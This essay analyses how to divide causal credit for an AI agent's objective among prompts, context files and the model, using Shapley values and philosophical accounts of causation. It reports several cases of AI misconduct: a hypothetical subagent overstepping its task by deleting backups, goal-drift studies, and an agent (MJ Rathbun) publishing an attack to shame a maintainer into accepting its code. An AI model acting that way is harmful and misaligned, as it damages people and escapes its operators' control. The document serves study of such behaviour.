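After an incident, a manager may want the causes as percentages, such as 60% from the instruction and 40% from the model. This makes sense for some kinds of damage. If two subagents clean up the same account, and one deletes 600 gigabytes of backups while the other deletes 400, the first caused 60% of the loss. The list of deleted files shows how much each subagent deleted, and each would have deleted the same amount if the other had never run.

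The objective of deleting old backups doesn't divide up like this, because the phrase "fix what you can" and the team's file didn't each supply a separate piece of it. A percentage would have to describe something else, such as how much each text raised the chance of that objective, and those separate effects don't sum to the combined effect. Removing either text alone lowers the rate from 80% to 20%, a fall of 60 points, so the two effects sum to 120 points. Removing both lowers the rate to 5%, a fall of only 75 points.

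### Why interacting causes have no natural shares

Geneticists faced this problem when they argued about how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two pairs of builders. If both men lay bricks, we can divide the wall between them by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot work out how much of the wall is due to each by comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks. Lewontin concluded that we can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event only if those causes are completely independent.

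Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, first asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physics can answer this because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the forces add. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 6 units and electricity alone by 4 in the same direction, the particle accelerates by 10, and 60% of that is due to gravity. Genes and environment have no such laws, because there is no height that a person's genes would produce without an environment. The same is true of a model and its context, because a task message leads to no objective until a model reads it, and a model with no context has no storage bill to reduce.

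Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The phrase adds 15 points without the file and 60 points with it. Without this interaction, the two texts together would give a rate of 35%. The combination adds another 45 points, and the reruns don't show how to divide them between the two texts.

Shah describes an extreme case in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. If an investigator varies one step while keeping the other wrong, each step looks fully responsible, and the effects sum to about 2 when the true total is 1. If the investigator resamples the other step instead of keeping it wrong, each step can look irrelevant, and the effects sum to about 0.

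### Dividing the variation instead

Geneticists usually respond to this problem by dividing the variation in height across a population, instead of one person's height, with a method called the analysis of variance. Engineers could do the same for a company's runs. Suppose the phrase and the file each appear in half of the runs, independently of each other. Each then accounts for about 42% of the variance in deletion rates across the four kinds of run, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 15%.

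Suppose the team adds the file to more projects, so that nine runs in ten load it. The phrase then accounts for 82% of the variance and the file for 13%, although the subagent responds to each combination of texts as before. If every run loads the file, it accounts for none of the variance, but removing the file would still lower the rate by 60 points wherever the phrase was present.

Lewontin's main objection was that the results of an analysis of variance depend on the mix of genes and environments in one population at one time, so they can't predict what an intervention would do. A trait can be 100% heritable and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, as can happen when doctors treat an inherited disorder of metabolism. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, also argues that the method is a poor measure of causal strength.

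Lewontin wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the result for every combination of genes and environment. Such tables are almost impossible to get for people, because nobody can raise the same person twice. But engineers can run the same model in as many contexts as they like, and the four rates in the backup example are a small table of this kind. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't keep effects separate from the measurable factors behind them. This is less of a problem here, because the factors are texts that engineers can add and remove.

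### The Shapley value

People can still divide the 75 points if they agree on a rule for sharing the interaction. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for games in which players can earn more together than apart. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as their expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

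For the backup example, we start with neither text and add them one at a time. Each text gets credit for the change in the rate when it arrives:

- If the phrase comes first, it raises the rate from 5% to 20% and gets 15 points. The file then raises it to 80% and gets 60.
- If the file comes first, the file gets 15 points and the phrase gets 60.

The *Shapley value* is the average over all the orders, so each text gets (15 + 60)/2 = 37.5 points. The two shares add up to 75, and the other 5 points are the *baseline*, the rate with neither text. With *n* factors, if *v*(*S*) is the rate when only the factors in group *S* are present, the value of factor *i* is

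φᵢ = Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! (*n* − |*S*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that contains *i*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in the group.

The case for this rule rests on four conditions, or axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* condenses into three:

1. **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change from the baseline.
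2. **Symmetry:** two factors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
3. **Null player:** a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.
4. **Additivity:** if we add two outcome scores together, each factor's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares.

No other rule satisfies all four conditions, which is a good argument for this one if you accept them. They are fairly easy to accept for average rates. For instance, if engineers test the subagent on two storage accounts and average the results, it seems right that the phrase's overall share should be the average of its shares on each account.

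But removing the file lowers the rate by 60 points if the phrase is present and by 15 if it isn't. A team that used the Shapley value of 37.5 points to predict the benefit of deleting its note would be wrong in both cases.

Averaging over orders is also a convention. The team wrote its file long before the orchestrator wrote the phrase, so someone could instead add the texts in chronological order, which would give the file 15 points and the phrase 60. Shapley's rule ignores chronology, which may be sensible, but that choice doesn't follow from the reruns.

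### What we count and what we compare it with

So far, we have treated the model as fixed. To include it as a third factor, we have to compare it with another model, just as we compared each text with its absence. Suppose the other model is cautious and never adopts the objective of deleting old backups, whatever it reads. Then any combination without the original model has a rate of zero.

The three factors can now be added in six orders. The phrase contributes nothing in the three orders where it is added before the model, 15 points in one order and 60 in the other two, for an average of 22.5. The file also averages 22.5. The model contributes between 5 and 80 points depending on when it is added, and averages 35. The phrase's share has fallen from 37.5 points to 22.5, although the original model's behaviour has not changed.

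The table compares this division with some alternatives. All of them describe the same 80% rate.

| Factors and comparison | Phrase | File | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two texts, with the model fixed** | 37.5 | 37.5 | not counted | 5 |
| **Two texts and the model, against the cautious model** | 22.5 | 22.5 | 35 | 0 |
| **The same, with the two texts counted as one factor** | 37.5 together | | 42.5 | 0 |
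| **Two texts and the model, against a model with half its rates** | 30 | 30 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| **Two texts and the model, against a model that always adopts the objective** | 22.5 | 22.5 | −65 | 100 |

The two texts get a combined 45 points and the model gets 35 when the texts are counted separately, but the texts get 37.5 and the model 42.5 when they are counted as one factor. Engineers could therefore use the same reruns to blame either the context or the model, depending on whether they grouped the texts.

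The shares also depend on how we divide a single text. Suppose that deleting either "fix" or "what you can" has the same effect as deleting the whole phrase. If we hold the model constant and count those two parts separately, each gets 22.5 points and the file gets 30. The instruction's share of the 75 points rises from 50% to 60%, and the file's falls from 50% to 40%.

The last row gives the model a negative share because it adopts the objective less often than the alternative would. That answer is reasonable if the company was choosing between those two models, but in general there is no obvious model to compare against. An investigator can at least try leaving out a text. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, uses the result of an empty prompt as its baseline and interprets the efficiency axiom relative to it. There is no equally natural "empty model", since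 a network with random weights would never adopt the objective but would never do anything else useful either.

Even a text's influence can be measured against alternatives other than leaving the text out. If "fix what you can" were compared with another phrase that produced exactly the same rates, the original phrase's share would be zero, the file's share would be 60 points, and the baseline would be 20.

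### Differences and ratios

Whether two factors interact can depend on how we measure their effects. In percentage points, the phrase has a much larger effect with the file (from 20% to 80%) than without it (from 5% to 20%). But as a ratio, its effect is the same, because it multiplies the rate by four in both cases. The file also multiplies the rate by four, and together they multiply it by sixteen, as we would expect from two causes that act independently.

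The effects of the two texts show no interaction in ratios only because we counted the runs in which the subagent adopts the objective. The share of runs in which it doesn't is 95% with neither text, 80% with one and 20% with both. Adding the first text multiplies that share by 0.84 and adding the second multiplies it by 0.25, so the effects do interact when measured this way.

The phrase and the file get equal shares on any of these scales because their effects are identical. When the effects differ, the choice of scale can change the split. Suppose the rate were 1% with neither text, 16% with only the phrase, 4% with only the file and 64% with both. In percentage points, the Shapley values are 37.5 for the phrase and 25.5 for the file, or about 60% and 40% of the total. In ratios, the phrase multiplies the rate by 16 and the file multiplies it by 4. Multiplying by 16 is the same as multiplying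 by 4 twice, so the phrase gets two-thirds of the credit and the file gets one-third.

A third option is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this scale to compare how features such as step counts and text lengths contribute to predictions of an agent's success. On this scale, the split is about 65% to 35%.

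A company that wants to know how many accounts are at risk should use differences, because an increase of 60 percentage points means 600 more runs in every 1,000. Ratios may be better for describing a mechanism in which each text multiplies an existing tendency. But they don't work for the cautious model, because no multiple of zero gives 80%. Both purposes are legitimate, but neither makes its scale the true measure of where the objective came from.

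### Degrees of causation

These shares all divide a rate, but the manager asked about one run. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, which suits a prediction better than an account of a past event. Some philosophers have therefore tried to define shares for single events directly.

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary member of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. It calls each such membership a specific contribution, which is all or nothing. But some events are necessary members of more of these sets than others, and an event's overall contribution is found by counting them.

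In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, all five members of a committee vote for a proposal. It would pass with the first member's vote alone, or with votes from any three of the others. Suppose we measure each member's influence by counting the sets of votes that include theirs and are sufficient to pass the proposal, with no unnecessary votes. The first member then gets 1/13 of the total and each of the others gets 3/13, although the first could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees therefore count, for each member, every sufficient set that would stop being sufficient without that member's vote, even if other votes in it are unnecessary. This gives the first member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

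They considered basing a measure on Shapley's work but rejected the additivity axiom for single events. They argue that combining two games creates a new structure of causes, so there is no reason to expect the old shares to add up. Additivity seemed harmless for average rates, but it is disputed for single events, which are what the manager cares about.

Their own measure does not distinguish between two cases that an engineer would need to fix differently. In the simplified version of the backup example, the subagent deletes backups only if both texts are present, and each text gets half the influence. Each also gets half when two texts both order the deletion and either would have been enough. The Shapley value also gives the same result in both cases, but the modified Halpern-Pearl definition distinguishes them.

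Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that causation has no degrees, but that several causes can contribute to different degrees to the same *causing*. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more if her arms are longer. Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough by itself. The measure is the probability of the effect given that cause, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes that acted together.

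If a committee's chair has two votes, its three other members have one each, and each person had a 50% chance of voting in favour, this method gives the chair a share of about 0.58 and an ordinary member 0.42 when those two together are enough for a majority. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, accept that such shares depend on features of the situation outside the agent's own action. For the phrase, one such feature would be how likely the subagent was to load the team's file.

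Kaiserman also acknowledges that the shares depend on what we treat as background. A driver's drunkenness might contribute 0.6 to a crash if the only other cause we count is a rainstorm, but much less if we add the tyres and the slope of the road. The account requires that the causes, together with the background, make the effect certain. Since the phrase and the file still leave a 20% chance of another objective, an investigator would have to count the random draws as a further cause or put them in the background.

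Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject degrees of causation for single events. They accept that one type of cause can be stronger than another across a population, which is the kind of claim that reruns support. In their title example, one author of a paper had the essential idea, another worked the most hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each contributed the most by a different measure. Baron, Beebee and colleagues see no reason to call one of those measures the degree of causation, since anyone who needs to know who worked longest can ask that directly.

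They also argue against combining the measures into one overall ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions:

- It handles every possible pattern of rankings.
- It agrees with the separate rankings when they all agree.
- It ranks two options without regard to how either compares with a third.
- It doesn't always follow one of the separate rankings.

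A defender could reply that measures of causation give numbers as well as rankings, so we could take a weighted average of the numbers. That would avoid Arrow's result, but someone would have to justify the weights.

Another argument that causation comes in degrees is that people readily rate causes on a scale, as they did in the experiment with the receptionist's pens. But Baron and colleagues point to later work in which people reported less confidence when they gave ratings near the middle. A middling rating may therefore express doubt about whether something was a cause, rather than a belief that it was a partial cause.

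### Where a stated baseline is enough

The Shapley value is still useful. Suppose one team owns the orchestrator, another owns the project notes, and they have to split the cost of a repair. If both accept the same model running without either text as the baseline, an equal split is a fair way to share responsibility for an interaction that neither team caused alone. They can agree to it without believing that half of the objective came from each text.

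Shares can also help engineers decide what to examine first. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces an output back to texts in a long context, gives the example of a model that can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from two texts among many irrelevant ones. If neither text is enough without the other, testing each text alone would miss both, while a Shapley calculation would credit both for their combined effect. The exact calculation can require a lot of computation, since twenty texts have more than a million combinations, so researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which the texts can be added.

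*SkillShapley* (2026) tested such a ranking. It calculated exact values for the blocks of instructions that make up an agent's skills, then removed the highest-ranked blocks first. Across three tasks, performance fell faster than it did with rankings from simpler methods, such as scoring each block by the effect of removing it alone. This is good evidence that the values can identify important instructions. But the test measured how well the agent did its task, and a block could matter a great deal for that without affecting which objective the agent adopts.

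The results may not carry over to another model. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that engineers add around a model to help it act as an agent, and found that interference among the components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A company that replaces its subagent's model would therefore need to rerun all four versions of the backup test before dividing the influence between the phrase and the file.

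## Whether an objective has one determinate source

If no percentage correctly states how much the phrase, the file or the model contributed to the objective, a sceptic could conclude that the objective has no source at all. Descriptions of agents can encourage this conclusion. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about a program for running personal AI agents, describes actions that emerge from a chain of instructions, model reasoning, tools and outside services. Harm from these actions doesn't always come from one clearly attributable decision.

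### The argument that there is no source

For the backup example, the sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. No single input contained the objective. The orchestrator never mentioned backups, and the team never told anyone to delete them.
2. Each input mattered only because of the others.
3. No neutral rule picks out one input as the source.
4. Therefore, there is no fact about the source of the objective.

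No input contained the objective in the backup example, but in many ordinary handoffs one does. If an orchestrator writes "delete backups older than ninety days" and the subagent sets out to do that, the whole objective was in the message. Even in the backup example, part of the objective's content has an obvious origin, since the team's note mentions old backups and the orchestrator's message doesn't. A cause also doesn't have to contain its effect, as when a dropped match starts a forest fire.

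The phrase and the file each raise the deletion rate from 5% to 20% without the other, so the claim that each input mattered only because of the others is too strong. Such dependence also wouldn't rule out a determinate source. Nobody concludes that there is no fact about what started a fire just because the match also needed oxygen and dry wood.

The claim about neutral rules is harder to answer. Norms often single out one cause, but neither text in the backup example is clearly more normal. The best reply is that a rule chosen for a purpose need not be arbitrary. A team deciding whether to delete its note has good reason to ask what the note contributed, and it can find out through reruns. But this reply gives up neutrality, because the engineers who own the orchestrator have a different purpose and will ask about the phrase.

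Even if all three premises were true, they would show at most that nothing makes one input *the* source, so the conclusion would not follow. A child has two parents, and no neutral rule makes one of them *the* parent, but there are still facts about who the child's parents are.

### Four meanings of "no determinate source"

Someone who says that an objective has no determinate source could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

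| Claim | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| **The source is unknown** | There is an answer, but nobody has found it | Records are missing, and recovering them would remove the doubt |
| **The source is plural** | Several inputs were causes | Removing any one of several inputs changes the objective |
| **The question is incomplete** | The answer depends on what we compare the objective with | Different comparisons give different answers, but each answer is stable |
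| **There is no fact** | Even a complete question has no answer | People agree on the evidence and the comparison, and nothing further could favour one answer |

In the backup example, the engineers have the log and all four deletion rates, so nothing important about the source is unknown. The rates support the claim that the objective has more than one source, since removing either the phrase or the file lowers the deletion rate by 60 points. The question of where the objective came from is also incomplete, because the answer could be the phrase or the file depending on which alternative the objective is being contrasted with.

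No experiment can directly show that there is no fact about where an objective came from, because failing to find an answer might mean only that we haven't looked in the right place. The claim that there is no such fact is most plausible for the single-run counterfactual, if each draw is truly random. Even then, it is still a fact that the phrase raised the chance of deletion.

If a context instead contains the same order to delete backups twice, the question of which copy the subagent followed might have no answer. Before concluding that, engineers should check the model's internal activity for signs that it drew mainly on one copy.

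### The factor that best fits the objective

People who think an objective has one source need a way to find it. They could look for the factor that best matches what is distinctive about the objective.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect but no irrelevant detail. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet.

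Proportionality helps engineers describe the orchestrator's contribution. If "sort out whatever you find" would have had the same effect as "fix what you can", they should attribute the effect to the open-ended permission to act rather than to the exact words. The permission and the words are two descriptions of one factor, just as red and scarlet both describe the triangle's colour. Proportionality doesn't help engineers choose between the phrase and the file, because those are separate factors.

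James Woodward, who restated proportionality in terms of interventions, also discussed a property called *specificity*, which is more useful here. A radio's power switch determines whether we hear anything, while its tuning dial determines which of many stations we hear, so the dial has the more specific influence.

Suppose the engineers now change one word at a time (these results are invented too). When they replace "backups" with "logs" in the team's note, the subagent usually sets out to delete old logs. When they replace "fix" with "archive" in the task message, it usually sets out to move old backups to cheaper storage. The note therefore controls what the subagent targets, and the message controls what it does to the target. The choice of model could also affect the objective, since a different model might interpret "fix" as permission to compress files but not to delete them.

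Specificity therefore favours a different source for each part of the objective. It favours one source overall only if a single factor controls every part, as when a task message contains an instruction to delete backups older than 37 days and the subagent adopts exactly that aim. This is common, and in such cases it is reasonable to call the message the source.

### The last decision that could have gone otherwise

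Someone could instead trace the objective to the last decision that was still open, much as Shah picks the latest step at which a new draw changes the outcome. In the backup example, 20% of reruns with both texts end in a different objective, so the subagent's own choice was still open. Under this rule, the subagent is the source.

The rule is very sensitive to the difference between near certainty and certainty. If the two texts led to this objective in 99% of reruns, the subagent would be the source. If they did so in 100%, the subagent's choice would no longer be open, and the source would instead be the orchestrator's earlier choice of words. It is strange to attribute the objective to a different agent on this basis, since the texts have almost the same influence in both cases.

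The last open decision can also come long after the objective first appeared. If the subagent could have dropped its plan at step 30 but didn't, the rule gives step 30, although the plan already existed. The rule is useful for deciding where to require a person's approval, but it doesn't show where the plan came from.

### The agent as author of its own inference

In the backup example, the subagent inferred the objective "delete old backups" from a diagnosis and a permission to act, though nobody had written it. We credit the detective, rather than the clues, with solving a case, so perhaps we should call the subagent the author of its objective.

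This is a fair description of where the aim first appeared. But the two texts had their effect through the subagent's inference, so the inference and the texts are not competing explanations. It is also unclear whether "the subagent" means the model or this particular run. The model adopts this objective in only 5% of reruns without the texts. The run includes the texts, so calling it the source doesn't separate the agent's contribution from theirs.

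Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, suggest making the question more precise by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

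Engineers could test the subagent similarly by telling it that the company has prepaid for its backup storage, so deleting backups would save nothing, and seeing whether it changes its plan. If it does, its own reasoning about the bill helped direct it to the backups. If it deletes them anyway, the aim looks more like the thermostat's, and the engineers should look for its origin in training or in the team's note. Even if the subagent changes its plan, it is not the only source of the objective, because someone else asked it to reduce the bill.

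### Ends, means and side effects

Whether the objective has one source also depends on whether "objective" means the result the subagent ultimately wanted or the means it chose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that covers both. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have been just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

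In the formal version, π is the policy that the agent followed, π̂ is an alternative, and *U* is the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is for it. A set of outcomes *Y* meets the main condition if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed as it would have been under π]

where E is the expected value. The set must also be minimal, which keeps out side effects. It can contain several outcomes, because an agent may act for several reasons that are enough only in combination.

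Suppose the subagent values a lower bill at 1 and the effort of deleting the backups at −0.1, and cares about nothing else. Deleting them is then worth 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows what doing nothing would be worth if each outcome were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| **The bill falls** | 1 | yes, as the end |
| **The old backups disappear, so the bill falls** | 1 | yes, as a means |
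| **The auditors lose their records** | 0 | no, a side effect |

The subagent therefore had two aims with different histories. The aim of lowering the bill came fairly clearly from the user's request, which the orchestrator passed on. The aim of deleting old backups depended on the phrase, the file and the model. Two investigators could disagree about whether the objective had one source simply because they were talking about different aims.

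Nobody can look up a subagent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. When they told GPT-4 they thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

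Ward and colleagues attribute the first intention to fine-tuning, the later training that made GPT-4 helpful and harmless, and the second to the prompt. The attribution to fine-tuning is plausible, but they didn't test a version of the model without it. They have better evidence about training from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, because there changing the training changed the agent's aim. An agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far end ignored a coin placed right in front of it and ran to the end, so by their test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places went for the coin wherever it was.

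The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Telling the subagent that its backups will expire tonight could similarly draw its attention to what the company would lose.

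What counts as an end also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the modeller leaves out an agent's real goal but includes something that directly affects it, their method labels that thing as the goal. If the engineers' model of the subagent omits the bill, deleting backups will look like the subagent's final aim. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related objection that the method relies on special variables that set how other variables behave, but Kenton and colleagues don't define which variables qualify. The same causal model can therefore contain an agent when written with those variables but not when written without them.

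### Objectives that agents take over from a history

Experiments on *goal drift*, an agent's departure from the goal it was given, provide real cases in which several factors contributed to an aim.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the models to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour low-emission companies. If an agent invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share of that money invested against the assigned goal. Every model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini kept a score of about zero for 30 steps.

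The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the assigned goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to it. This supports the claim that the objective had more than one source. Neither the history nor the model is enough to explain the drift by itself, since GPT-5.1 resisted the same history and Qwen had kept to its goal before receiving it.

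In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt as if it had said from the start to minimise emissions. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Anyone who read only the system prompt would expect them to be minimising emissions, but they were still pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues could not say whether the models had missed the change or had chosen to continue.

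An agent can drift without having a new aim. In a longer, two-phase test, most models that took over a drifted history identified the right goal and put new money into profitable companies, but failed to sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this failure as drift, but the new purchases fitted the assigned goal, so keeping the inherited shares may reflect poor execution more than a different objective.

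A vague prompt may explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini followed the goal fully only when the prompt stated that it had to use the entire budget, including shares it already held. Menon and colleagues note that a model might depart from a vaguer prompt because it is unsure what the user wants or because it interprets the prompt to suit its existing preferences. Swapping the goals could help separate these explanations, since uncertainty should cause mistakes in both directions, while a preference should cause more in one direction than the other.

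*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind, with pressure from comments in the code. Across three pairs of values, agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to act against those values. This is evidence that model dispositions contributed, provided the comments were equally persuasive in both directions, which can be hard to ensure. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) found stronger drift in one version of an experiment but could not tell whether the models' preferences or subtle differences between the texts caused it.

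### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal under a policy that requires a human who understands the code. The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

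The agent gave its reasons in another post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted his 25% speed improvement, but he had closed the agent's 36% improvement without a technical review. It called its response a counterattack and wrote that projects should judge code on merit. These reasons fit what it did, but like any stated reasons, they are a hypothesis to test. The post doesn't mention the person who ran the agent or the instructions it had received.

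That person, the operator, later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh then estimated the odds of three explanations:

- **75%:** the agent acted autonomously, with minimal involvement from the operator.
- **20%:** the operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it happening and approved it.
- **5%:** a person wrote the attack, or prompted it by hand in a chat, and pretended to be an agent.

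These figures are degrees of belief about what happened, so the 75% doesn't mean that the agent contributed three-quarters of the objective. The second explanation combines two situations. An operator who ordered the attack would be a source of the objective, but one who merely approved it would help explain only why the attack was published, because the agent would already have had the aim.

The main evidence for autonomy is that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was running continuously, but the operator could still have sent it a message during those eight hours. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, points out that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do this kind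 of thing while staying in full control.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of other OpenClaw agents, found that they rarely acted without explicit instructions and usually asked their operators what to do. That is some evidence against MJ Rathbun's autonomy, but its operator had told it to schedule almost everything for itself and often answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me".

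If the agent did act autonomously, the next place to look for the source of its objective is its personality file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh considers two accounts of how these lines got there. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, which would fit the spelling mistakes and the human-sounding tone of some lines. Or the agent may have changed it over time, since OpenClaw's default file invites an agent to edit it and other lines look like AI writing. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, but said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

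According to *No One to Blame* (2026), neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. Much of that uncertainty comes from missing records. The table separates the questions that full logs would settle from those that would remain open.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| **Did a person write, order or approve the attack?** | The operator's messages and the agent's full trace |
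| **Who wrote "Don't stand down", and when?** | The edit history of SOUL.md |
| **Was that line in the context when the agent planned the attack?** | The saved context |
| **Would the agent have been less likely to attack without it?** | Reruns with the same model |
| **Would this particular run have ended differently without it?** | Possibly nothing, if the draws were random |
| **Was the line, the model or the rejection the source?** | Nothing, until someone names a comparison |

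Who wrote the line "Don't stand down" and whether it affected the agent's behavior are separate questions. If reruns showed that removing the line made attacks much rarer, it would have had causal influence whether the operator or the agent wrote it. Proof that the operator wrote it would not show that it had any effect, since a tendency in the model might have led the agent to attack Shambaugh just as often with the default file.

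The reruns may no longer be possible. The operator switched between models from several providers, so engineers would need to know which one was running and still have access to it. If that model is gone, nobody may ever learn how much the line mattered, but that would not show that there was no fact to find.

Suppose the edit history had survived and showed that the agent added the line after reading posts on Moltbook. The agent would have written the line itself, but the posts might have suggested it, OpenClaw's default file invited the edit, and the operator left the agent to run with little supervision. Full logs would list all of these influences but would not establish which one was the source of the objective.

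Narrower questions have better answers. The operator's instructions plausibly explain why the agent responded on a blog rather than only in the GitHub discussion, since the operator says they told it to set up a website, blog often and document its engagement on GitHub. Those instructions explain much less about why it attacked Shambaugh personally rather than criticising the policy. The personality file and the model are more likely sources of that choice.

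## From causing an objective to being responsible for it

When the user in the backup example says the plan to delete old backups "came from the orchestrator", they may want the company that runs the orchestrator to pay for the lost data. Reruns can show how much the orchestrator's message contributed to the plan. Whether the company should pay also depends on what people allowed, what they could have known and what they had agreed to.

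### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that an objective "came from the orchestrator" can mean that the orchestrator caused it, authorised it, could have foreseen it or is answerable for it. To *authorise* an objective is to give the agent the right to pursue it. To be *answerable* for it is to owe an explanation, a repair or a payment. For each of the four relations, the table gives an invented case in which that relation holds and the other three do not.

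| Relation | Someone to whom only this applies |
|---|---|
| **Causing the objective** | An engineer who wrote the note about old backups years ago, when the company had no agents that could delete anything, and who has since left |
| **Authorising it** | An administrator who approved a standard set of permissions for the board, with no way of knowing that it covered deleting backups. The subagent never saw the permissions and would have had the same objective without them |
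| **Being able to foresee it** | A consultant who has seen the same model delete backups elsewhere and has no connection with this company |
| **Being answerable for it** | A firm that bought the company the day after the deletion and took over its debts |

When a manager gives an employee a direct order, all four relations usually apply to the manager. With agents, the relations can more easily apply to different people, because one person may write the notes, another set the permissions and a third start the run.

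Some legal rules treat authorising as a separate route to liability. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a person can count as the publisher of a defamatory statement in English law either by taking part in its publication or by authorising it. The operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun might therefore count as a publisher without writing any of the post.

### Degree of responsibility

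Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number for how close an event came to making the difference to an outcome. They started from an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. An event that is not a cause of the outcome has a *degree of responsibility* of 0. For a cause, the degree is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event alone.

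In their main example, eleven people vote and the majority wins. If the result is 11–0, no voter could have changed it alone. Five others would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch would reverse it. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed it alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

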